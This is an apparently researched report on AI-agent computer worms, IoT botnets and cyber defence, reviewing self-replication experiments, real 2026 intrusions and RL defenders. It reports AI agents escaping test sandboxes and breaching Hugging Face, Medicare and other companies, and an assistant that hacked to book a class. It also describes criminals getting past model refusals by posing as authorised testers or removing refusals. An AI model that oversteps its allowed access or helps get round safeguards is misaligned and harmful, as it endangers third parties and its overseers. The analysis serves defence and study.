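The slow agent would need about 35 days to capture 300,000 devices, the most the fixed script could ever capture. It would then overtake the script if nobody had stopped it. The third attacker has the agent's reach and the script's speed, so an adaptive worm would have an advantage only against devices that a prepared attack can't handle.

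### Growth on a test network

To measure how fast an adaptive worm spreads, a team led by the University of Toronto released a language-model-driven worm on an isolated virtual network of Linux, Windows and IoT machines for the paper *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. According to The Hacker News (2026), they ran the experiment 15 times on 33 deliberately vulnerable machines. The worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines, or 70% of the network and about three quarters of the machines it targeted.

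The worm took about five days to reach half of the 33-machine network. Getting there from one machine takes about five doublings, so the worm must have doubled roughly once a day, about 19 times slower than Mirai in its early hours. The team attributes the slow pace to the hundreds of language-model calls the worm made for each target.

At one doubling per day, a botnet would grow from 100 devices to half a million in about two weeks. This extrapolation is not a reliable forecast, because the test conditions favored the worm. The researchers had chosen machines with known weaknesses, so the worm seldom wasted time on targets it could not break into. It could also reach every machine from every other one. The researchers describe this as a worst case and expect that even basic divisions within the network would have held the worm back considerably.

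Nevertheless, this is good evidence that one program can spread through a mixed network by choosing different attacks for different machines, which Mirai could not do. It is much weaker evidence about IoT devices in homes, because an average over 33 mixed machines doesn't show how well the worm did against cameras or TV boxes.

### Anthropic's TV boxes

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic experimented with language models that copy themselves to other, cheaper devices and run there. They conclude that small models may be months away from being able to do this on IoT devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect the number of copies to double over a period of days.

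They first tested whether a small model could get a language model running on hardware it had not seen before. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the first generation of small models succeeded 45% of the time, while later generations, which could read notes from earlier copies, succeeded up to 84%. If this step were the only limit on growth, the improvement would shorten a three-day doubling time to about 1.6 days.

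These results support Zhou and Freeman's claim that such a program could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own, but only when it comes to getting software to run on a device, which is a different problem from breaking into it.

For a second experiment, they bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each. Each had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, so they divided the model among all 15. It ran at 0.39 tokens per second, which means a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The experiment showed that about $825 of hardware can run a fairly capable model, but the boxes did not break into any systems.

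In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole copying process on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They placed a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working language model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the process. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could carry out many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

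Such mistakes add up quickly. If copying takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes all ten in only 35% of attempts. At 98% per step, it completes them in 82%. Small models that often fail could therefore succeed often after a modest improvement. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call this a rough estimate.

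The test with GLM-5.2 was also small. With four successes in five trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 28% to over 99%.

### Whether the test was too easy

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. Nolan quotes him as complaining that the researchers' own testing software started the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that access to the target machines was "deliberately left unauthenticated." Kurtzer argued that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*.

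*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-replicating agent and an agent starting to copy itself on its own initiative, and concedes that current systems may have no lasting motivation to do the latter. Kurtzer is right that a worm instructed to spread is not evidence that an agent would do so on its own initiative, but this objection does little to make a deliberately released worm less plausible.

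The missing login is a more serious weakness. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that it makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. In the growth model, they set *p* for the break-in close to 1, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would get past even a simple password. This is less unrealistic for some devices, since many of Kimwolf's TV boxes didn't require a password either. The hard part there was reaching them from outside the home, which the experiment also left out because the worm started on the same network as its targets.

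Zhou and Freeman also ran the model that directed the copying on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small for it. This seems the most important limitation, although it gets less attention than the missing login. The danger they describe is a program with no central point to shut off, but in this test shutting off one server would have stopped the directing model. The TV boxes could run a language model without the server, but that model did no attacking, and nobody has yet shown both on the same devices.

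Kurtzer's criticism therefore applies more to the claim that IoT devices will soon host independent worms than to the individual results. The experiments show that most of the parts of such a worm exist, but not whether they would work together at a useful speed.

### Where the decisions are made

An attacker could choose attack steps with a small policy, a language model running on the captured devices, or a language model on a central server. These options need very different amounts of computing power.

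| Source of decisions | Memory needed on the captured devices | What limits growth | Central point to shut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small RL policy | About 19 kB for the policy | The attacks that people prepared | None for the decisions |
| Language model on the devices | About 13 GB per copy | Slow hardware and large transfers | None for the decisions |
| Language model on a server | Very little | The server's capacity and cost | The server or the account |

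The figure for the small policy comes from Janisch and colleagues' shared-weight network, which had 4,684 parameters. At four bytes each, they would fit on almost any device. A 26-billion-parameter language model needs nearly 700,000 times as much memory, even at half a byte per parameter. But the small policy can only choose from a fixed list of actions, so the malware would also have to contain every attack on the list, and the policy would gain no new ones as it spread. The policy could reduce wasted attempts, but Mirai's operators were very successful even though most of their attempts were wasted.

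A language model running on the devices might cope with situations nobody had prepared for, but on hardware like the TV boxes it can generate very little text for each new device it attacks. At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of 15 boxes produces about 34,000 tokens per day. For the total number of boxes to double every three days, each group has to capture another 15 every 4.3 days, which leaves about 9,700 tokens per capture. Matching Mirai's early speed would leave only about 170 tokens, roughly the length of a paragraph.

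Even 9,700 tokens could be too few, because the worm in the Toronto-led study needed hundreds of calls for each target. The agents could save most of this effort by reusing an attack on identical boxes, or they could use a smaller model or faster devices. Anthropic's expected doubling time of days must depend on something like this if the devices are as slow as these. The boxes in the experiment were also part of one test setup, whereas most homes in a botnet would have only one or two. The pieces of the model would then have to exchange data over home internet connections for every token, which would probably be slower.

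Copying the model also takes time. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, sending 13 GB from one home to another takes almost three hours. An agent could easily double its numbers every several days despite this delay, but it could not spread as fast as Mirai did. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a copy would probably take a day or more, and that internet providers could notice such large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate.

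Stanciuc also gives Anthropic's estimate of a very large botnet's computing power. A network the size of Kimwolf, with over two million devices, would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which data centres use to run AI. That is about 50,000 devices per chip. Forty chips would fill five ordinary AI servers. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the operator could get the same computing power for about $2,900 per day without capturing any devices.

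Most criminals would therefore have little financial reason to run a language model on cameras and TV boxes. Home computers would be more useful. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that its two smaller models have fewer than 40 billion parameters, a threshold Epoch AI uses for models that fit on a top consumer graphics card. Few IoT devices have comparable hardware.

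Running the language model on a central server avoids the problem of weak hardware, but it limits how fast the botnet can grow. When the model runs on captured devices, each new group of devices adds computing power for further attacks. A server's capacity stays the same unless the operator pays for more, so once the server is fully occupied, the botnet grows at a constant rate instead of doubling repeatedly.

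For example, suppose a service can run 1,000 attacks at once, each attack takes eight minutes and half of them succeed. The botnet would gain 3,750 devices per hour and reach half a million in about five and a half days, compared with 40 days if it doubled every three days. At CheckMate's average of $0.68 per task, the million attempts needed would cost $680,000, although an operator who reused attacks on identical devices would need far fewer.

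A provider could close the operator's account, but this would not remove malware already on the devices, and the operator could move to another provider. Mirai also depended on servers, and Antonakakis and colleagues found 484 addresses of servers that controlled it. A central server makes a botnet easier to disrupt, but there may be many operators, each with their own server.

Without a central point, defenders can end the spread only by removing copies faster than they multiply. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where such replicators "are here to stay". The growth model supports this concern in one respect, because even a very slow worm will not die out by itself as long as r is larger than c, though it might do little damage if it has few devices and a long doubling time.

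### Measuring the missing numbers

The most useful measurement would be the average number of working copies that each copy produces before someone removes it, similar to the number epidemiologists use for diseases. In the growth model, it is r/c while most devices are still uncaptured. If a copy captures a new device every four days and survives for ten, it produces 2.5 others and the worm spreads, but if it survives for only three days, it produces 0.75 and the worm dies out.

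Researchers could estimate this number safely on an isolated network of real IoT devices with their normal firmware and settings, separated by ordinary home routers. The language model would have to run on the devices themselves. The researchers would count a copy as successful only if it went on to capture another device, since a copy that starts up may still contain an error that stops it from spreading. They would also need to follow several generations, because the notes that helped later copies in Anthropic's experiment could also pass on mistakes.

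Researchers should attack the same network with a fixed script, a small policy and a script whose attacks an agent had prepared. For each attacker, they should record attempts per hour, the share that succeeded, the types of device captured and the computing time used, and count devices that the attacker crashed as losses. If the policy captured many types of device that neither script could, and did so faster than defenders could realistically clean them up, that would be strong evidence for the threat of an adaptive worm. If the script with prepared attacks captured nearly all the same devices, agents would be useful mainly for writing better scripts.

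Researchers can't determine K in a laboratory, because it depends on how many vulnerable devices people own and how their networks are arranged. They need observations of real botnets, like those of Antonakakis and colleagues. The clearest sign that an attack agent was doing what a script cannot would be a botnet that, unlike Mirai, began to capture new kinds of device while its code stayed the same.

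## What AI agents have done in real intrusions

Attackers used language models in many intrusions in 2026, so the two views of attack agents and IoT networks can now be compared with real events. Much of the evidence comes from files or chat logs that attackers left where investigators could find them. This evidence is unusually detailed, but it probably over-represents careless attackers. Most of the investigators work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the role of AI.

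### Firewalls, gateways and a Linux botnet

The campaign that most resembles a mass IoT intrusion ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. These firewalls stand between an organisation's network and the internet. Like home routers, they run their own firmware, and attackers can often reach them from outside.

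The attacker got in much as Mirai did. The attacker used scripts to scan for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and to try commonly reused passwords. AWS did not see the attacker exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Language models wrote many of the attacker's scripts and planned the next steps inside victims' networks, but a person had to carry out those plans.

The plans often failed. The attacker's notes list closed ports, patched services and exploits that did not fit the target's software version. When this happened, the attacker could not find another way in and moved on to an easier target. Even so, the attacker obtained complete databases of login credentials from several organisations.

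The break-ins support the sceptics, because they relied on exposed firewalls and weak passwords and required no adaptation. They averaged about 15 firewalls a day, while Mirai had infected 64,500 devices after 20 hours. However, each firewall led into an organisation's network, and AWS thinks that working on this scale would once have taken a much larger and more skilled team. The models therefore seem to have made a mediocre attacker more productive without making the attack adaptive. AWS recommends several of Amazon's own security products in the report, but it is probably not exaggerating the threat, since it also reports that basic precautions stopped this attacker.

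Affiliates of two ransomware groups gave their agents more to do. Affiliates break into organisations and use the groups' software to lock the victims' data until they pay. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company SOCRadar, which estimates that the affiliates targeted 62 organisations. They got in through remote-support software, gateways for remote workers and other systems at the edge of the network. For each victim, a person wrote a prompt, an agent carried out the steps and the person reviewed each step. This must be faster than working by hand, but the number of attacks still depends on how many steps someone can review.

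SOCRadar found that reused passwords helped these attackers more than anything else. In one case, a single password opened the remote-access gateway, the servers, the backups and the security software. Either an agent or a script could try that password in more places than a person would bother to.

Joe Security's *ToxNetV2*, published in August 2026, describes the case closest to an IoT botnet with AI in charge. The malware runs on Linux devices with 64-bit ARM processors, which are common in TV boxes but also in some servers. Ordinary devices in the botnet scan, spread and flood targets with traffic, as in older botnets. Only the operator's controller uses a language model. It works in a loop:

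1. The controller collects data on the state of the botnet and its own machine.
2. It sends these data to GLM-5.2, the model that completed Anthropic's copying test, through an online service run by Nvidia.
3. It turns parts of the reply into a list of proposed actions, such as changing files or running a program.
4. The operator approves the whole list with one command, although a few minor actions, such as logging, need no approval.

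The model therefore gives advice on running the botnet but does not choose how to attack each device. Analyzing the malware's code can show what the botnet is able to do, but not whether the advice is good or has helped the operator capture more devices.

### A botnet of eight computers

*Six Minutes to Compromise*, by the security company TrendAI, has the most complete record of a criminal working with an agent. TrendAI obtained 200 session logs from March and April 2026 in which a Russian-speaking criminal used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The criminal's botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic and included no IoT devices.

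The criminal made requests in Russian, for example asking which machines were online, and the agent did the technical work. Its biggest job was to move the botnet to a new control server after firewalls and antivirus programs had begun blocking the old connection. In six minutes, the agent read a guide from an earlier session, set up the server and fixed two connection errors without help.

The infected computers did not reconnect during those six minutes, though, and none had reconnected when the criminal returned from a break about an hour and a half later. The agent took up to 52 more minutes to find that the old server was still receiving some of the traffic. All eight computers were back two hours and 40 minutes after the work began. That is still quick for someone who did none of the debugging, but much longer than six minutes.

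TrendAI also reports that the AI wrote 89% of the text in the logs and the criminal 11%. The amount of text is a poor measure of who did the work, since a short request can lead to pages of code. The agent did all the programming and, by TrendAI's estimate, 90% of the troubleshooting, which is a better sign of its importance.

Everything needed to rebuild the control server fits in three text files totaling about 5 kB. If other criminals work the same way, shutting down a server will disrupt a botnet for hours instead of weeks. This could matter for IoT botnets too, because police and companies often target their servers. But Kimwolf had about 250,000 times as many devices as this botnet without any known help of this kind, so a shortage of server administrators can't have held IoT botnets back.

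The criminal did ask Gemini for something closer to a worm, a program that would scan a network and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini refused, although it had accepted the criminal's claim to be an authorised tester in many other sessions. TrendAI found that when Gemini kept refusing, the criminal gave up and turned to other tasks. A more determined person could have tried a different model.

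### Agents that work without approval

Google has the strongest claim to have found a fully automated attack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes a system of several agents that Google's analysts named exploit_agent. The system watches for patches to widely used software. When a patch appears, it compares the old and new code, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and uses it. Google considers the attack the first intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, but Otto does not say how many victims there were.

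Some attackers have adopted tools made for penetration testers. Google saw two open-source testing frameworks used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. Two weeks earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had advised defenders on intrusions that use such frameworks. Google benefits from interest in the security services and AI models it sells, but the worry that intruders would also use testing software has clearly come true.

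Other reports describe large teams of agents. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a criminal whose agents stole thousands of login credentials. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers another such system. Counts of agents or stolen passwords are hard to interpret, because a script can also collect thousands of passwords.

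*BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by Acronis, which sells backup and security software, is more informative because it includes the failures. One operator in Taiwan built a team of 12 agents, some to maintain the system and others to find flaws and attack. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and online shops. Acronis confirmed that universities and emergency service providers were breached and that medical and personal data were stolen. It lists no IoT devices among the targets.

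Commercial models helped this operator build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and Chinese open-weight models also refused. The operator therefore used local hardware to run models whose refusals had been removed. These were less capable and made many mistakes. The operator had also told the agents not to ask for help, so they made decisions a human attacker would not have made. For example, they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their task.

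This partly supports Rob T. Lee's argument that AI providers can restrain attackers. They had less control over the ransomware affiliates, who got past refusals by rewording their requests as authorised tests. Acronis doesn't know how the models in its own case would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation.

Attackers can also use models that belong to other people. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that searched for AI servers exposed to the internet and used their models for its reasoning. The server's owner pays for the computing, and no provider can trace the work to the attacker's account. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without approval and listed about 74 tools, including some for stealing passwords and managing botnets. A separate request contained a program for mining cryptocurrency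 on the victim's machine.

Symantec, a security company, caught the agent with a decoy server that recorded the instructions but did not run the tools, so the case shows what the operator intended but not whether the agent captured anything. The agent could find plenty of real servers. Sysdig, another security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on your own hardware, and says it saw an attacker use such a server to direct a hacking tool in June 2026. If stolen computing is this easy to get, the cost of running a model will not restrain attackers as much as Lee expected. But many of these servers probably run small models, and the operator in the Acronis case was already struggling with the limits of local models.

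### Intrusions by AI companies' own agents

The most capable agents to break into real systems did so by accident. Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* dates the Hugging Face breach to 22 July 2026. According to Forkast, a trade news site, OpenAI later told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had taken about 17,600 actions against OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They used previously unknown flaws, gained full control of Linux machines and took over clusters of servers. If about 700 agents took part, each averaged 25 actions, so dividing the work must have made a long attack much easier to manage.

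Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, traces Google's incidents to the same defects in test environments that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that researchers also linked further attacks to OpenAI's agents.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. Agents outside AI labs can cause similar problems on a smaller scale. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man's AI assistant that turned to hacking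 after he asked it to book a sold-out fitness class.

The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence that agents can carry out a long attack on real systems without anyone approving the steps. It supports the view that adaptive attackers are dangerous and makes Amodei's forecast of a persistent botnet more credible. It is much weaker evidence about IoT devices, because the agents attacked companies' servers, had OpenAI's computing power, and did not need to keep control of many scattered devices with 4 GB of memory or less.

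### How quickly attackers use new flaws

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after the patch, and exploit_agent automates this comparison. Defenders have to install the patch before somebody has a working exploit. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

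Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but according to Otto, most did not work and AI had probably written them. SC Media UK found in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

These five days are evidence against the idea that AI almost immediately turns every published patch into a wave of successful attacks. They don't rule out fast attacks, because at least one exploit worked against the decoys, and quiet intrusions can take months to discover. Website owners also had far more warning than usual. Few owners of an obscure camera would hear about a flaw in it, and almost none would take it offline for a few days as a precaution.

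Google's count of zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, is more worrying. Google found 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight in 2025. If monthly counts varied only by chance around 11, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. The true odds are less extreme, since one group may use several flaws at once, but the rise is probably not due to chance. It is unclear whether AI caused it, because better detection would also raise the count.

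For IoT, *The Industrialization of Botnets* reports that botnets now exploit flaws within hours of disclosure and still use old ones that owners have not patched. Verma, Patel and Dulude of TrendAI studied several botnet groups, and routers were among the exposed devices. "Within hours" is alarming but imprecise. Defenders would also want to know the typical delay and how many disclosed flaws botnets never use.

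The delay matters less for IoT devices than for well-run servers, because so many IoT devices stay unpatched for so long. Ignoring zero-days, the time during which an attacker can use a flaw is:

exposure = time until the owner installs the patch − time until a working exploit exists

If the owner installs the patch first, the exposure is zero. The table uses invented patching times to show what would happen if attackers cut the time they need from seven days to six hours.

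| System | Time until patched | Exposure with an exploit after seven days | Exposure with an exploit after six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run web server | 3 days | None | 2.75 days |
| Neglected router | 90 days | 83 days | 89.75 days |
| TV box that never gets a patch and lasts five years | Never | 1,818 days | 1,824.75 days |

The server goes from safe to vulnerable. The router's exposure rises by only 8%, and the TV box's by less than half a percent. Faster exploits therefore mainly threaten organisations that patch within days. They would matter more for IoT devices if several botnets competed for them, because the first botnet to infect a device can shut the others out. But that would affect which botnet controls a device more than how many devices are compromised.

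### What kind of agent attackers used

All the attack agents in these cases ran on language models, not on policies trained in simulated networks. A likely reason is that an attacker can rent, steal or download a language model and use it immediately.

Attackers do follow the research. AWS found that the attack plans in the firewall campaign cited academic work on offensive AI agents. An attacker could also use a small reinforcement-learning policy without investigators noticing, because they identified the language models in these cases largely from prompts, session logs and plain-language instructions. A policy of a few thousand numbers inside malware would leave none of these. The absence of such policies from well-documented cases is reasonable evidence that they are rare, but not that nobody has tried one.

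### Telling an agent from a script

None of these cases involved an agent that worked out its own way into large numbers of IoT devices. Such an agent might be hard to recognise, because a single intrusion by an agent can look exactly like one by a script. AWS identified AI-written code partly by comments that only repeated function names, but such code doesn't show whether an agent made decisions during the attack.

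Researchers could get better evidence from decoy devices that imitate one model of camera but differ in a detail. One decoy might answer a failed login with a sentence explaining that the login page has moved. A script would normally continue down its list or stop, while an agent could read the sentence and go to the new page. Suppose scripts reach that page by chance in 2% of visits and agents go there in 50%. One such visit would multiply the odds that the visitor is an agent by 25, and independent reactions to two such clues would multiply them by 625. A person could also follow the clues, but not on thousands of decoys at once.

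Delays that grow with the length of the device's replies would also suggest that a language model is processing them, because longer replies take a model more time. A script's author could imitate this but would have little reason to.

These tests would miss an agent that prepared attacks for a script to run, because only the script would contact the decoys. Researchers would instead have to look at how the botnet changes over time. If its operators began adding attacks on dozens of new device models every week, including models previously too rare to be worth the effort, they would probably have automated the preparation. A large team of human specialists could produce the same pattern, so it would not be conclusive.

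The attackers' own files could directly prove that an AI agent ran a campaign. In Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026), investigators began with unusual login activity and the forensic analysis of one compromised network device, which led them to an IoT botnet operator's exposed working directory. If a directory like this contained prompts, the infected devices' replies and a model's decisions about what to try next, that would be direct proof that an agent ran the campaign. A fixed table of device models and matching attacks would point to a script, and drafts of that table in a model's chat logs would show that an agent had helped write it.

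## Whether defenders of IoT networks gain as much

Owners and manufacturers can run the same attack agents as criminals, and can do so first. They can also give the agents information that an intruder has to work for, such as an organisation's list of devices and software versions or a manufacturer's source code. Mass production lets an attacker reuse one attack against every camera of the same model, but it also lets the manufacturer write one repair for all of them. If agents can find flaws at low cost, the manufacturer could remove many of those flaws before selling any cameras.

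AI can also write some of the patches. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year competition for systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. IoT firmware contains a lot of open-source software, so manufacturers could use such patches.

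A patched library protects a device only after the manufacturer adds it to the firmware and the device installs the new version. If 60% of manufacturers added the patch and half of their devices installed the update, only 30% of devices would be protected, however quickly the AI wrote the patch. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US health department, told CyberScoop that patching a flaw in health care takes an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries. If an agent reduced the time needed to find and repair a flaw from 30 days to one, and a hospital then took 491 days to install the patch, the total time would fall by only 6%, from 521 days to 492.

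Some IoT devices stay vulnerable because nobody writes a patch or nobody installs it. Google held the manufacturer of the TV boxes in the XCPE botnet responsible for the malware, so reporting the problem to the manufacturer would have achieved nothing. Agents therefore help defenders most where somebody manages the devices and can replace those that can't be fixed.

### Testing a fleet with permission

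A hotel group with 2,000 cameras, door locks and thermostats of 40 different models might test them with a system like the one proposed in *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026). In that design, one language-model agent plans the attack and several others each carry out one phase of it. The researchers have not yet published results, so the design shows what a careful test might include but not how well it would work.

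The hotel group first has to decide what the agents may attack. In ALIoTh, the client supplies an inventory with each device's name, make, model and software version. OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, is trying to set general rules for such tests in its *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*. The standard has 173 requirements, 26 of them about scope, but it is only at version 0.1.0. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends network filters that stop an agent from leaving the agreed scope, and contracts that cover liability for what it does.

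This step fails if the inventory is wrong, and an address that belonged to a thermostat last month might now belong to a guest's tablet. Many devices also depend on the vendor's servers, which the hotel group has no right to attack, so the test could miss the easiest way in. The filters need to run outside the agent's control, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already escaped from a test environment.

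The agents should then practise on a replica. Pironti and colleagues plan to use a camera, a smart plug and a gateway for device messages, all with known flaws. The hotel group could buy one unit of each of its 40 models, but devices of the same model may run different firmware. If 5% of the cameras run an older version, a randomly chosen camera has a 95% chance of not running it. The testers would need 59 randomly chosen cameras for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. With an accurate inventory, they could pick one device for each version, which would be much cheaper.

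Even an attack that worked on the replica could crash a live device. ALIoTh's planning agent chooses the action with the highest score:

score = chance of success × impact − λ × risk

The impact is the flaw's severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10, the risk is something like the likelihood of disrupting a service, and λ is between 0 and 1. If the risk is a probability, even a certain crash deducts at most 1 point. An exploit that is certain to crash a service, with an 80% chance of success and a severity of 9, would then score at least 6.2. The agent would choose it over a harmless test with a 90% chance of success and a severity of 6, which would score 5.4.

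Pironti and colleagues therefore add a fixed rule that halts potentially disruptive actions, whatever their score. This is safer, but it works only if the rule's author knew which actions were disruptive. An ordinary scan that doesn't harm a server may still freeze an old door lock. The hotel group should test one live lock, wait, then test ten more before continuing, so that an unexpected crash doesn't lock every guest out at once. This would still miss damage that appears only when a lock next restarts.

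ALIoTh also requires a person to approve high-impact operations, such as changing firmware. If the agents asked for approval 20 times per device, the hotel group would receive 40,000 requests. Answering them at one minute each would take 667 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving everything long before the end. Approving each action once per model would reduce the work to 800 requests, or about 13 hours, but the reviewer would have to trust that devices of the same model behave alike.

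The last step is to measure what the test achieved. Pironti and colleagues plan to record how quickly the agents gain control, how often they succeed and how much text they process. None of these measures includes repairs, so a test can be a success by ALIoTh's measures before anyone has repaired a device. Suppose the agents broke into 600 of the hotel group's 2,000 devices. Updates exist for 350 of the 600, and a second test confirms that 280 are now safe. The hotel group replaces another 50 and moves 100 to a separate network, which leaves 170 as exposed as before.

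Counting repairs is better, although staff could raise the count by fixing the easiest flaws first. The hotel group should also record how many days each device remained exposed, and give more weight to devices through which an attacker could reach door locks or payment systems.

### Defenders trained by reinforcement learning

RL can also train software to respond to attacks. At each step, a defence agent receives alerts and chooses an action, such as removing a malicious program, restoring a machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy. Rice, Park and Kwasinski know of no organisation that uses such an agent to protect a live network (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, 2026). The systems in use today follow fixed playbooks.

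Most of the evidence comes from the CAGE Challenges, public competitions in which defence agents protect a simulated company network. A defender loses points for each problem the attacker causes and for restoring machines, so a perfect score is 0. In the second challenge (2022), the attackers followed one of two main fixed strategies. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022) entered six trained defenders, and one that combined the votes of many policies took second place.

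They then changed one of the attackers so that it sometimes wasted a turn by attacking a machine it already controlled. Five of the six defenders lost between 11% and 65% more points against this less efficient attacker, while a simple rule that only restored machines lost 9% fewer points. The trained defenders still lost far fewer points than the rule, 25 to 42 compared with 175, but they had evidently learned behavior that depended on a particular opponent.

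Changes to the network hurt performance more. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, their best entry lost three times as many points as before. Adding new routes between machines, a mismatch the team considers more likely in practice, increased its losses by only about 25%.

More varied training may help defenders. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) trained one defender against one of two attackers and another defender against both. The first defender did slightly worse than the second, even against the attacker it had trained on.

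The fourth challenge has a larger network and several cooperating defence agents. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used RL to train a language model with seven billion parameters to plan attacks on specific defenders. Another model turned each plan into a program. These attacks increased the losses of four defenders by 628% on average. Rice and colleagues tested two of the same defender designs, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, against an attacker they had adjusted by hand to gain control faster and do more damage.

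| Defender | Usual attacker | Attacker adjusted by hand | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 | −850 |

The comparison is approximate because the first two columns of scores come from Rice and colleagues and the last from Masukawa and colleagues. But a few changes made by hand hurt H-MARL Expert's score almost as much as training a language model did, so weak defenders may explain more of the 628% than a clever attacker does. Masukawa and colleagues also trained a separate attacker for each defender and let it practice against that defender as much as they liked. A real intruder would rarely have that opportunity.

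A defender can recover if it trains against the new attack. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) returned to the second challenge and gave a trained attacker two new abilities, flooding machines with traffic and breaking in with less chance of detection. They measured the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the most important server. Against KEEP, this share rose from 0 to between 43% and 71%, depending on which new abilities the attacker had. After KEEP trained against the attacker, the share fell to 8% or less, and KEEP did only slightly worse against the old attackers.

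This is encouraging, but Potteiger and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the improved KEEP. They also found that the winner of the original competition was vulnerable even when the attacker had no new abilities. The trained attacker disrupted the winner's server in 66% of steps, though the two fixed attackers never reached it.

Competition scores are a poor guide to small differences between defenders. Rice and colleagues repeated KEEP's evaluation and found an uncertainty of about 20 points from chance alone, while less than five points separated first and second place on the official leaderboard. The simulator also does not carry out an order to restore a machine if the defence agent is still busy, but it still deducts a point. Penalties for restoring machines made up 41% of KEEP's losses.

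*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, recommends training defending agents against attackers that adapt. It also warns against giving the defending agents "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, that no real monitoring tool could provide. A British programme moved a defending agent from a simulator to real hardware with some success, but only after a great deal of engineering.

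IoT networks would add to these difficulties. The CAGE networks consist of computers and servers that a defender can inspect and restore, whereas the owner of a camera can often do little more than restart or disconnect it. RESTRAIN does simulate a smart home, but its defence agent only had to block false reports.

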